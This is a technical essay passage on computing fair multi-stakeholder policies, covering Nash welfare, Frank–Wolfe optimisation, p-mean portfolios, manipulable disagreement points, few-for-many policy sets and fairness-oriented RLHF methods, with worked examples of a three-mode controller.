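*W* = (ln *J*₁ + … + ln *J*ₙ)/*n*,

because the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the product. As before, utilities count from the disagreement point.

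A function is concave if its value at the average of two inputs is never below the average of its values at those inputs. The sum, the average logarithm, the minimum and every equality-favouring OWA are concave. Because utilities are linear in the frequencies, any of these makes *W* concave in the frequencies too, so if no small change improves a policy, no large change does either.

A system with 50 states and two actions in each has 100 unknowns, whether it serves three people or a million, because each person only adds a term to a sum. Calculating everyone's utility takes 100 multiplications per person. For a million people that is 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

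Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) study this program in *FairDICE* and point out that it extends the Eisenberg–Gale program, a classic way to compute how a market divides goods among buyers with fixed budgets. Maximizing Nash welfare determines everyone's utility uniquely, although several policies may produce those utilities. To recover a policy from the frequencies, the operator divides *d*(*s*, *a*) by the total frequency of state *s*, which gives the probability of action *a* in that state.

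Some safety limits fit into the same program. A cap on the share of time that the system spends in hazardous states is linear in the frequencies, so it adds one constraint. A rule that forbids an action in some state sets one frequency to zero.

### The Frank–Wolfe method

Do and Usunier's iterative method for Gini welfare is a version of a method Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Each round solves only an ordinary planning problem with one reward function. For Nash welfare, the operator multiplies each stakeholder's reward function by 1/*J*ᵢ(π) rather than a rank-based weight, and averages the results. A planner then finds the best policy for this average, and the operator mixes it into the current policy by averaging their occupancy measures.

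The weight 1/*J*ᵢ is the slope of the logarithm at *J*ᵢ. An extra 0.01 of utility raises the product more if it goes to someone with 0.1 than to someone with 0.6, so people with less utility get more weight in the next round.

The operator also has to decide how far to move towards the planner's policy. An exact line search finds the mixture of the two policies with the highest welfare. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) uses an approximate version of this search for a related planning problem.

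Suppose the operator of the three-mode controller starts by running each mode a third of the time. Each of the 600,000 people who value A has a utility of 1/3 and therefore a weight of 3, so running A all the time scores 0.6 · 3 = 1.8 on the averaged reward function. B scores 0.9 and C scores 0.3. The planner picks A, and the line search moves the policy 40% of the way toward always running A.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Scores of running only A, B or C | Gap | Next move |
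|---|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8 | 40% of the way to A |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% of the way to B |
| (0.525, 0.3, 0.175) | 1.143, 1, 0.571 | 0.143 | 15.8% of the way to A |
| (0.6, 0.253, 0.147) | 1, 1.188, 0.679 | 0.188 | 6.3% of the way to B |

The policies approach the Nash policy, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The planner never picks C, because C started with too much time and every move towards A or B reduces C's share.

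### What the optimality gap guarantees

The gap in the table is the best available score minus the current policy's score. With these weights, the current policy always scores exactly 1, because each person contributes *J*ᵢ/*J*ᵢ. The gap is therefore

*g*(π) = max over π′ of [*J*₁(π′)/*J*₁(π) + … + *J*ₙ(π′)/*J*ₙ(π)]/*n* − 1.

The gap is also the largest average percentage gain stakeholders could get from switching to another policy. Proportional fairness requires the gap to be zero, so its size measures how far a policy is from proportional fairness. At (0.525, 0.3, 0.175), switching policies can raise utilities by at most 14.3% on average.

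The gap also limits the loss of welfare. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so no policy's geometric mean of utilities can be more than 14.3% above the current policy's. This bound is cautious, and the Nash policy's geometric mean is only 2.4% higher.

The argument that puts the Nash policy in the core also shows that, if nobody's utility is negative, no group could use its proportional share to raise every member's utility by more than the gap. The 600,000 people who value A can claim 60% of the time and currently have 52.5%, so they could gain exactly 14.3%.

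The operator can compute all this without running the planner again, because the planner has already found the policy used in the formula. The natural stopping rule is to end the run once the gap is small enough. With an exact line search, welfare never falls from one step to the next, but the gap can rise, as it does in the last row of the table. In this example the gap first drops below 0.01 after 12 steps, at about 59.5% A, 30% B and 10.5% C.

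For smooth objectives, *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) proves that the shortfall after *k* steps is at most a constant divided by *k* + 2. The logarithm isn't smooth near zero, where its slope grows without limit. This causes a problem for a common alternative to line search, which moves 2/(*k* + 2) of the way at step *k*. If *k* starts at zero, the first step would move the controller all the way to A, leaving 400,000 people with zero utility and infinite weights.

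Programmers often avoid this by maximizing ln(*J*ᵢ + ε) for some small constant ε, but the constant changes the result by moving everyone's zero point. In the controller, C's share becomes 0.1 − 0.7ε. It falls to 9.3% when ε = 0.01, and those who value C get nothing once ε reaches about 0.14.

### Why the right weights are not enough

Maximizing a weighted sum can fail to select the Nash policy even when the weights are right. With the weights at the Nash policy, running only A, only B or only C each scores exactly 1, so every split among them ties. A planner using those weights might run A all the time.

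Kim, Lee and colleagues give a similar example with two actions and two objectives. The first action gives rewards of 1 and 4, and the second gives 3 and 1. Nash welfare is highest when the system takes the first action 58.3% of the time. With the matching weights, about 0.545 and 0.364, both actions are worth 2, so again every policy is optimal. Searching through weight vectors therefore can't reliably find the Nash policy. The Frank–Wolfe method succeeds because it keeps the mixture as well as the weights.

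### Maximizing the minimum

The egalitarian policy is the solution of a linear program:

maximize *t*, subject to *J*ᵢ(π) ≥ *t* for every stakeholder *i*.

For the controller, this gives equal thirds. The program needs one constraint per distinct reward function, as does the search for a change that nobody opposes.

The Frank–Wolfe method can't simply replace it. If the controller starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), C is worst off, so the method moves towards C until B and C are equal, at about (0.455, 0.273, 0.273). From there, moving towards either B or C takes time from the other, so the line search stops, although equal thirds would raise the minimum from 0.273 to 0.333. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions the usual fix, replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation.

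Another solution is a game between a planner and a regulator who sets the weights. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the current weighted sum, and the regulator then raises the weights of people who did badly under it. If the planner runs A, the regulator shifts weight to those who value B and C, and the planner soon switches policies. The average of the planner's policies approaches the egalitarian one.

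If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a standard rule for updating the weights brings the minimum utility to within ε of the best possible after about ln *n*/(2ε²) rounds. For ε = 0.01, that is about 5,500 rounds for three stakeholders and 69,000 for a million. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with *n*, but each round still requires calculating everyone's utility.

### When the shortcut fails

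The operator may be unable to randomize, which can make the best policy much harder to compute. Suppose a system hands out items one by one, with one state per item and one action per possible recipient. If it can randomize, the welfare program finds the best policy quickly. If it can't, it must divide indivisible items. Even when there are only two people and they agree on what each item is worth, checking whether an equal split exists is NP-complete. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that maximizing Nash welfare for indivisible items is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division.

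Fan and colleagues use this construction to show that a different goal is hard even for a system that can randomize. The welfare program applies the welfare function to people's expected utilities. They instead apply it to what people receive in each run, and then take the expectation. If a coin toss gives everything to one of two people, their expected utilities are equal, but in every run one of them gets nothing.

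For example, suppose the controller runs for only ten days and picks mode A, B or C at random each day, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance that C never runs is 35%. A controller that keeps a record of the modes it has run can schedule exactly six days of A, three of B and one of C.

Memory can greatly increase the Nash welfare a policy achieves. In another of the paper's examples, a random person receives 1, and the system then chooses one person to leave out while everyone else receives 1. A policy that remembers the first recipient can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A policy that looks only at the current state leaves out the first recipient with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise someone ends up with zero, which makes Nash welfare zero, so the policy's expected Nash welfare is 1/*n*.

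The operator can restore the ordinary program by adding past rewards to the state, but the number of states then grows very quickly. After 100 days with 20 modes, there are more than 10²¹ possible tallies. The distinction between applying welfare to expected totals and applying it to each run matters less for a system that runs for a long time and keeps randomizing, because each person's actual average approaches the expected one. Kim, Moondra and colleagues recommend using expected totals when a policy will run many times, and individual runs when a single run matters most.

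Some objectives aren't concave. Suppose the controller's operator wants to maximize the number of people with a utility of at least 0.4. The split (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) satisfies 900,000 people. But if the method starts from equal thirds, nobody reaches 0.4 and no small adjustment to the split changes that, so the method has no direction to follow. The rank-based approval rule has the same problem.

Finally, the world model may have too many states to list. A system with 30 on/off components has about a billion. The operator can then solve each planning problem with reinforcement learning, which finds a good policy without visiting every state. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) takes this approach for warehouses. Its algorithm uses a game like the one above, runs Frank–Wolfe steps within each round,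 and trains a neural network for each planning problem.

Using a learned planner weakens the guarantee, because the planner may miss the best policy and so understate the gap. Suppose the controller is at (0.525, 0.3, 0.175) and the learning algorithm fails to discover mode A. The best policy it finds scores 1, so the calculated gap is zero instead of 0.143. The operator therefore knows only that the true gap is at least as large as the reported one. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the score of any policy, which linear programming can compute for small models.

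The theoretical results look much worse if the system also has to learn how its environment works. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds on the Nash welfare lost while learning, and both grow exponentially with *n*. Much of this growth occurs because the product of utilities can itself be as large as *H*ⁿ in an episode of *H* steps with rewards of at most 1. As a share of that maximum, the upper bound grows only linearly with *n*.

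### Experiments with learned policies

Fan and colleagues tested an algorithm called Welfare Q-Learning, which is designed to achieve high welfare in each run. For every state and action, it stores an estimate of each person's future reward. It then chooses the action with the highest welfare, counting both past rewards and estimated future ones.

In one simulation, a taxi serves several pairs of origins and destinations, and each pair counts as one stakeholder. In the other simulation, an agent collects gold, gems and swords, and each resource is a separate objective. The algorithm reached higher Nash welfare in both simulations than the best fixed weights did, averaged over 50 runs. It also beat a policy that optimizes each objective in turn, though only slightly in the taxi simulation. When Fan and colleagues raised the value of swords, the agent with fixed weights switched to swords and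 ignored gems, while the Nash agent kept collecting roughly the same mix.

The algorithm learned more slowly with more stakeholders. Its table holds one number per stakeholder for every state and action, so adding stakeholders increases the number of updates needed to fill it. The paper leaves open whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

*FairDICE* is closer to ARIA's idea of finding a bargaining solution with offline reinforcement learning, but it maximizes welfare directly from the recorded data, without mapping a frontier. It adds only one number per objective, which acts as that objective's weight.

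Kim, Lee and colleagues first tested this approach on a small maze with three goals, using 300 recorded runs of a policy that moved at random. They measured equality with Jain's index, which is 1 when all objectives score equally and 1/3 when only one of three scores above zero.

| Policy | Sum of returns | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy that produced the data | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained to maximize the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
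| Trained to maximize Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

Near-perfect equality reduced the total by less than 5% here. The method also produced balanced visits in a version with eight goals. On five simulated robot tasks with two objectives each, it matched or beat the best result that three earlier methods achieved across 30 weight settings. It also did well on a sixth task with three objectives.

However, the recorded data influence the answer, because the method penalizes policies that differ too much from the one that produced the data. It can't evaluate those policies reliably. In the example with two actions, maximizing Nash welfare alone means taking the first action 58.3% of the time. With data from a policy that took it 70% of the time, the method produced a policy that takes it 66.1% of the time. Past behaviour therefore acts somewhat like a default, even though nobody chose it as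 the disagreement point.

*Bargaining Over Bias* simulates 20 stakeholders who negotiate three settings for an AI system: the fairness threshold, the weight on harms and how much accuracy to give up. A procedure that first narrows the options with medians and then applies Nash bargaining gave a total satisfaction of 4.06, against 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. Nash welfare isn't designed to maximize the total, so this isn't strong evidence against it. Choosing three settings is also far simpler than choosing a whole policy.

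### Language models tuned for several groups

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's choices between answers and then trains the language model to score well on it. A single reward model tends to favour the majority. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, learns separate reward models for groups with different preferences and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

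According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), this has become the standard approach to fairness between groups, but it has trouble with small minorities. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate, and the method then optimizes heavily for that inaccurate score. *SharedRep-RLHF* tries to correct this by using everyone's data to learn the traits that groups share.

*TriAlign* (2026) adds a Nash term to the usual objective, maximizing the groups' average reward plus a constant λ times the average logarithm of their rewards. For the controller, with λ = 1 and every person counted equally, this gives about 68% A, 25% B and 7% C, which lies between the utilitarian and Nash policies. Unlike pure Nash welfare, the result depends on the scale of the rewards, so λ has no natural value.

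Optimizing the minimum directly doesn't always produce the highest minimum. *APPA* (2026) tunes language models for groups whose data stay separate, and reports detailed results for eight countries and eight US demographic groups. On one task with the country data, its adaptive method raised the worst group's alignment score to between 0.81 and 0.84, compared with 0.66–0.72 for the untuned models. A version that always trained on the lowest group's reward gave consistently lower worst-group scores than the adaptive method. One possible reason is that the lowest score is a noisy and rapidly changing target, similar to the corner where the line search got stuck.

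*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that limits distortion for many groups at once, including overlapping ones, using only one comparison from each user. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best fixed lottery over answers and that of the learned one. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a thousand groups need only about twice as much as 30. It is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so halving that group's size doubles the data needed.

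The tests used people's coffee ratings and artificial ratings from a language model, and distortion fell in every group. However, the learned policy can give each group different answers. That works for a chatbot, but not for an electricity grid or a rule that applies to everyone, so the groups still conflict in those cases.

### The largest problems solved so far

The largest direct welfare computations come from markets. In the Eisenberg–Gale program, each buyer has a budget and values some of the goods, and the solution maximizes the budget-weighted sum of log utilities. Gao and Kroer (2020) explain in *First-Order Methods for Large-Scale Market Equilibrium Computation* that general-purpose solvers scale poorly because they have to solve a huge system of equations at every step. Simpler methods that follow gradients need more steps, but the computation per step usually grows only with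 the number of non-zero valuations.

In *PDHCG*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran such a method on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (2026) solves a variant in which buyers may keep some of their money. Both papers used artificial markets with up to 4,000 goods.

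| Buyers | Liu and colleagues, one GPU | 2026 solver, one GPU | 2026 solver, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 100,000 | 8.3 s | 4.4 s | 1.1 s |
| 1,000,000 | 116 s | 47 s | 5.9 s |
| 10,000,000 | 590 s | 232 s | 34 s |

When Liu and colleagues went from one million to ten million buyers, the number of non-zero valuations and the running time both grew about fivefold, as expected if running time is proportional to the amount of data. They also solved a market with 2,557,841 real users of the Chinese retailer JD.com and 27,330 products in about 20 minutes, using clicks as a stand-in for how much people valued each product and drawing the budgets at random.

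A market is easier than a shared policy in one respect, because each unit of a good goes to one buyer, while all the controller's stakeholders share the same split. But the shared policy has far fewer unknowns. The warehouse inspection problem of Alamdari and colleagues has 243 states and six actions, and therefore 1,458 frequencies. With a million different stakeholders, the reward functions would contain about 1.5 billion numbers, roughly four times the number of non-zero valuations in the largest market. Those numbers would fit in the memory of one of these GPUs, so the arithmetic is not the obstacle for a model of this size.

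Learned policies are much further behind. *FairDICE* handled eight objectives, and the transport planner based on Lorenz dominance handled ten. The recommendation experiments had 13,000 to 15,000 users, but each user got a separate list. None of these learned systems came with a safety certificate or a proven upper limit on how much welfare a better policy could add. A verified policy for a million people therefore looks feasible today if the world model is small enough to list and somebody can supply a million credible reward functions, but a chatbot meets neither condition.

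## Finding out what a directly computed policy hides

A solver that maximizes Nash welfare returns one split for the controller: 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. The result doesn't show what the people who value C would get under a slightly different criterion, or whether one person's data could have changed the whole split. A frontier would show some of this, but with many stakeholders it is too large to compute. The operator can instead change one input at a time, solve again and compare the resulting splits.

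### Changing the welfare function

The average, the product and the minimum belong to one family of welfare functions, the *p*-means:

*W*ₚ(π) = [(*J*₁(π)ᵖ + … + *J*ₙ(π)ᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1 gives the average utility. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way as the Nash product. As *p* falls towards −∞, the formula approaches the minimum utility. Lower values of *p* therefore give more weight to people who are badly off.

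The best split for the three-mode controller gives each mode a share proportional to the size of its bloc raised to the power 1/(1 − *p*).

| *p* | Best split (A, B, C) | Average utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0 (Nash) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| −1 | (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) | 0.40 | 0.19 |
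| −∞ (egalitarian) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The people who value B get between 30% and 34% of the time for every *p* at or below 0, so the choice of *p* within that range hardly affects them. The disagreement over that choice is mostly between the other two blocs.

Welfare scores can hide how much is at stake in such a dispute. At *p* = 0.5, the Nash split scores 95% of the maximum, although it gives the people who value C almost five times as much time as the best split does. The operator can measure this slack by finding the highest and lowest utility each bloc could get while total welfare stays within 5% of the maximum. If the welfare function is concave, this means solving two more convex problems per bloc. Under Nash welfare, C's share can be anywhere from 3% to 22% within that margin. If the utility estimates could be off by 5% or more, the computation hasn't really settled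 how much time C should get.

### A short list of policies for every *p*

An operator who can't defend a particular *p* can compute a portfolio, a short list that contains a nearly optimal policy for every *p*. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues give an algorithm for this. The operator first picks an accuracy α, such as 0.9, and then does the following:

1. Start at *p*₀ = −ln *n*/ln(1/α) and find the best policy there. For any lower *p*, the *p*-mean is so close to the minimum that this policy still reaches at least α times the best possible welfare.
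2. Use a line search to find a higher *p* up to which the policy remains good enough.
3. Add the best policy for that new *p* to the list, and repeat until the list covers everything up to *p* = 1.

The line search works because a *p*-mean never falls as *p* rises. If a policy's welfare at the lower end of an interval is at least 90% of the best possible welfare at the upper end, the policy reaches at least that share of the best possible welfare at every *p* in between, so one comparison can cover a whole interval. When the comparison fails, the algorithm solves the problem at the midpoint and moves one end of the interval there.

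Between one policy on the list and the next, the best possible welfare rises by a factor of at least 1/√α, except perhaps at the last step. Over the whole range it can't rise by more than κ, the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest. The list therefore contains at most

1 + 2 ln κ/ln(1/α)

policies. For α = 0.9 and κ = 100, that is 88, whether the system serves three people or three billion.

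The bound on the portfolio's size doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders because the portfolio only has to cover different values of one number, *p*. Covering every way of weighting the stakeholders is much harder. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, a 2025 paper on that problem, gives a size bound with the number of objectives minus one as an exponent.

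The number of problems to solve does depend on *n*, but only through ln ln *n*. Going from a thousand stakeholders to a million adds about one halving to the bound for each line search. (Each problem still takes longer to solve with more people.)

The guarantee requires every reward to be strictly positive. The controller doesn't meet this condition because running A is worth nothing to the people who value B, so κ is infinite. But bounding the list's size only requires the ratio of the best average utility to the best minimum utility. For the controller this is 0.6/0.333 = 1.8, which limits the list to 12 policies for α = 0.9. A much shorter list can still be useful. Equal thirds alone reaches at least 55% of the best welfare for every *p*, and adding the split for *p* = 0.5 raises this to 83%.

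Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems: a simulated taxi with four routes, aid for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and a health programme run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. The programme sends weekly voice messages about maternal and child health, and health workers can phone a limited number of recipients to keep them engaged. The experiment used data on 2,100 recipients over 12 weeks.

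| Problem | Policies in portfolio | Share of best welfare, worst *p* | Same number of policies from random *p* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 9 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 43 |
| Health calls | 3 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 15 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 69 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 44 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 144 |

For the health programme, a target of only α = 0.60 produced a portfolio of three policies. Each helped different age and education groups, so staff could compare the three without first debating the value of *p*.

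Each problem was easy to solve in these tests because the algorithm chose from a fixed pool of trained policies, 200 for the health programme. If each solution requires a new training run, 69 runs may be too many. Kim and colleagues also offer a method that needs less computation because it solves only one problem per policy. It starts with a very low *p* and *p* = 1, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the interval that seems worst covered. With seven policies, it reached 0.990 on the health problem. Learned policies also make the guarantee less reliable. A taxi portfolio of eight policies reached only 0.87, less than the portfolio of three, probably because the training was noisy.

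### Moving the zero point

Moving a stakeholder's zero point can change which policy a *p*-mean selects, unless the *p*-mean is the average. Suppose the 600,000 people who value A would be worse off than everyone else with the system switched off, and the operator counts them as starting 0.5 lower. Their gain is then *a* + 0.5, and the three blocs' gains add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Nash welfare divides this total in proportion to bloc size, into 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15. Subtracting the 0.5 gives a split of 40% A, 45% B and 15% C. The largest bloc's share falls by a third, from 60% to 40%, because its members would be worse off than everyone else without the system.

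People therefore benefit from seeming to have a good fallback. If a bloc with a share *w* of the population convinces the operator that it could get a utility of *f* without an agreement, while everyone else's fallback stays at zero, its mode gets

*w* + (1 − *w*) · *f*

of the time. A claimed fallback of 0.1 raises A's share from 60% to 64% and C's from 10% to 19%. Small blocs gain more from the same exaggeration.

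A single person can do even more damage, because Nash bargaining leaves nobody below their fallback. If one of the 600,000 people who value A claims a fallback of 0.9 and the operator believes it, the controller has to run A at least 90% of the time, even if a million other people report honestly.

The parties should therefore not set the zero themselves. They may even make their fallback worse on purpose. In 1953, Nash analysed a game in which two players choose what they will do if talks fail, knowing that these threats will determine the bargain. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) works through an example in which the threats would leave the players with −3 and 2. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) constructs a case in which even a small random change to the disagreement point benefits one player on average.

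It is safer to assign zero utility to a situation that nobody can influence. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) studies people who sort themselves into groups, where anyone left alone has a utility of zero whatever they report about the others. Having the controller switched off is a similar baseline, as long as being without it is about equally bad for everyone.

Setting the zero by formula protects it from lobbying, but it can still depend on arbitrary modelling choices. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) uses each person's average utility over all the options. For the controller, that would be 1/3 for everyone, and the three baselines would add up to all the available time, leaving equal thirds as the only choice. If the engineers listed mode C as two identical actions, the baselines would become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and C would get half the time.

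Even fixing the zero doesn't make people honest about the rest of their utilities. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that people can gain by lying under Nash bargaining even if everyone has a uniform fallback and values each item at either 0 or 1. According to *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022), any method that always maximizes Nash welfare when allocating indivisible items is "obviously manipulable", even with three people and four items.

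The operator can solve the problem for each zero that somebody could reasonably defend and publish the range of answers. If C gets between 9% and 12% under all of them, the dispute about the zero probably isn't worth much time. If the range is 5% to 30%, the choice of zero matters more than the choice of solver and needs its own public decision.

### Adding one unusual stakeholder

Another cheap test is to add one imaginary person and see how far the policy moves. Take again one person who alone values a fourth mode, D. The result depends on the welfare function and on the scale of the person's utility, where *d* is D's share of the time:

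| The added person's utility | D's share under the sum | Under Nash welfare | Under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 0% | About a millionth | 25% |
| 1,000,000 · *d* | 100% | About a millionth | Almost 0% |
| 0.001 · *d* | 0% | About a millionth | 99.7% |

Maximizing the sum of utilities lets one person with a large enough scale control the whole system, while maximizing the minimum gives that control to the person who is hardest to please. To give the person in the last row as much utility as everyone else, the operator has to run mode D 1,000 times as long as each of the other modes, which leaves all million stakeholders with a utility of about 0.001. The Nash split hardly changes in any of the three cases.

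Such a person may just be an error in the data. With a million inferred reward functions, at least one is likely to be on the wrong scale. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 fixes the last two rows but doesn't change the first, where the egalitarian rule gives one person as much of the system as 600,000 others.

Intermediate values of *p* give intermediate answers. The person in the first row gets D for a little over five hours a year when *p* = −1, and almost 10% of the time when *p* = −10. An operator who wants to help badly off groups without giving any one person this much power could use the test to decide how low *p* should go.

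Nash welfare fails differently when somebody values only a mode that the controller doesn't have. Their gain is zero under every policy, so the product of everyone's gains is also zero under every policy, and the rule can't distinguish between policies. The minimum fails in the same way.

The operator has to find such people before optimizing. For each distinct reward function, the operator solves one linear program to find the largest gain that someone with that function could get without pushing anyone else below their disagreement point. The operator should remove anyone whose largest gain is zero from the product, but keep the constraint that they end up no worse off than without an agreement. The others can all gain at once under a random mixture of the policies found in this step.

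A person who could gain at most a millionth counts as much as anyone else in the product, but a person who can gain nothing is left out. The operator should therefore report how many people it removed. If it removed 100,000 people instead of one, the set of available policies is probably missing something that many people need.

### Serving people with several policies

The tests so far assume that everyone must share one policy. Some systems can offer several and let each stakeholder use the one that suits them best. In *few-for-many* optimization, a few solutions cover many objectives, and each objective needs only one solution that serves it well.

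Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Few for Many*, introduced a formula for this called Tchebycheff set scalarization. In terms of policies, it looks for the list π₁, …, πₖ that solves

minimize maxᵢ λᵢ · [*J*ᵢ* − max(*J*ᵢ(π₁), …, *J*ᵢ(πₖ))],

where *J*ᵢ* is the best utility stakeholder *i* could get from any policy and λᵢ is a weight. The bracket is the stakeholder's shortfall under their favourite policy on the list, and the method makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. Because the maximums have sharp corners, gradient methods converge slowly, so Lin and colleagues also developed a smoothed version. Smoothing has a second benefit. The original formula can have optimal lists that include dominated policies, but with positive weights the smoothed one can't.

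In a test on 128 randomly generated objectives, where lower values are better, the method's five solutions gave the worst-served objective an average value of 0.19. Five solutions from randomly weighted versions of the ordinary method gave it an average of 3.56. The first method also handled 1,024 objectives with at most 20 solutions.

Choosing a list of policies still requires a welfare function. Suppose the controller's stakeholders could use two separate policies. Lin and colleagues' formula with equal weights would allow one policy that runs only A and another that divides its time equally between B and C. Everyone would then get a utility of at least 0.5. Maximizing total utility would instead produce one policy that runs only A and another that runs only B. This raises the average utility from 0.8 to 0.9, but the people who value C get nothing.

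Later work mostly uses the total. In *An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization*, Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that keeps a population of only five or ten solutions. Each step adds a new solution and removes the one whose removal worsens the population's result least. With five solutions, the algorithm beat all six rival methods on each of the existing test problems. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) applies similar formulas to the search for good solutions that behave differently.

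Finding the best list is NP-hard, even when the operator only has to pick from existing candidates. *Covering Multiple Objectives with a Small Set of Solutions Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses a greedy method, repeatedly adding the candidate that most improves total coverage. This method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. Picking five of 10,000 policies for a million people this way takes about 50 billion comparisons, which is feasible.

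A few solutions can cover many objectives only if many of those objectives have similar optima. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they built their new test problems by turning three objectives into as many as 100. If a controller had a million modes, each valued by a different person, five policies could fully satisfy at most five people.

More importantly, many systems, such as electricity grids, can't run several policies side by side. If the operator alternates between policies, each person gets the average of them all, which is again a single randomized policy. Even a chatbot's policy on helping with cyberattacks affects people who never use the chatbot.

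Giving each person their own AI agent doesn't avoid the problem if the agents draw on the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent that served everyone. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a single agent. In larger teams, many agents never acted.

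Adding a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value closed the gap for groups of four and eight. But the ranking is a shared policy, so somebody still had to decide whose jobs mattered most.

### Why people may still need to see the trade-offs

All these tests assume the operator already has everyone's utilities. A frontier helps when people can't say what they would accept until they see what is available, as with the committee weighing helpfulness against harmlessness.

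*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. The traveller might accept a lower rating for meals at less than half the price, but can't say how much lower without knowing which restaurants are on offer. In the paper's experiments, an AI agent had ten chances to get feedback from a simulated user before planning a trip. Agents that showed the user concrete plans scored 9.7 points higher on a 100-point scale at identifying acceptable plans than agents that asked about preferences. Correcting the request by a single trade-off led the same planner to an acceptable plan up to 4.6 times as often.

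The simulated user seems realistic enough for this purpose. When 20 people judged plans in 12 scenarios, most of them agreed with it in 11 and they split evenly in the other. But they were judging trips for one traveller, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing options helps people with opposed interests agree. Seeing the options might also make it clearer to them what they stand to lose.

Developers have a similar difficulty with weights. A developer who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and get a model that behaves quite differently than they intended. Kim, Moondra and colleagues therefore compute a small set of language models that includes a nearly optimal one for every weighting (*Many Preferences, Few Policies*, 2026). With four reward dimensions, their grid had 14,911 weightings. They trained only 11 or 12 models,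 used these to prove that the remaining weightings were already covered, and kept five.

They also show why evenly spaced weights can give a poor set of options. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same answer as a model with all the weight on safety. Their method chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced a visibly different answer. However, the guaranteed size of the set still grows exponentially with the number of rewards.

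Someone also has to choose which options to show. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) proves that finding the most representative subset of Pareto-optimal options is NP-hard under several definitions of "representative", even if every objective is yes-or-no. A committee that sees only three policies may assume that no others are possible.

With more than a few blocs, the operator can show slices of the frontier. Each slice starts from the computed policy, holds all but two blocs at their current utility, and traces how much one of the two would lose if the other gained. For the controller, holding B at 30% leaves 70% to divide between A and C, so the slice is a straight line. Computing ten points for each pair takes 30 solutions for three blocs and 1,900 for 20. The slices leave out deals among three or more blocs, but they show the people who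 value C whose time would be cut to give C more.
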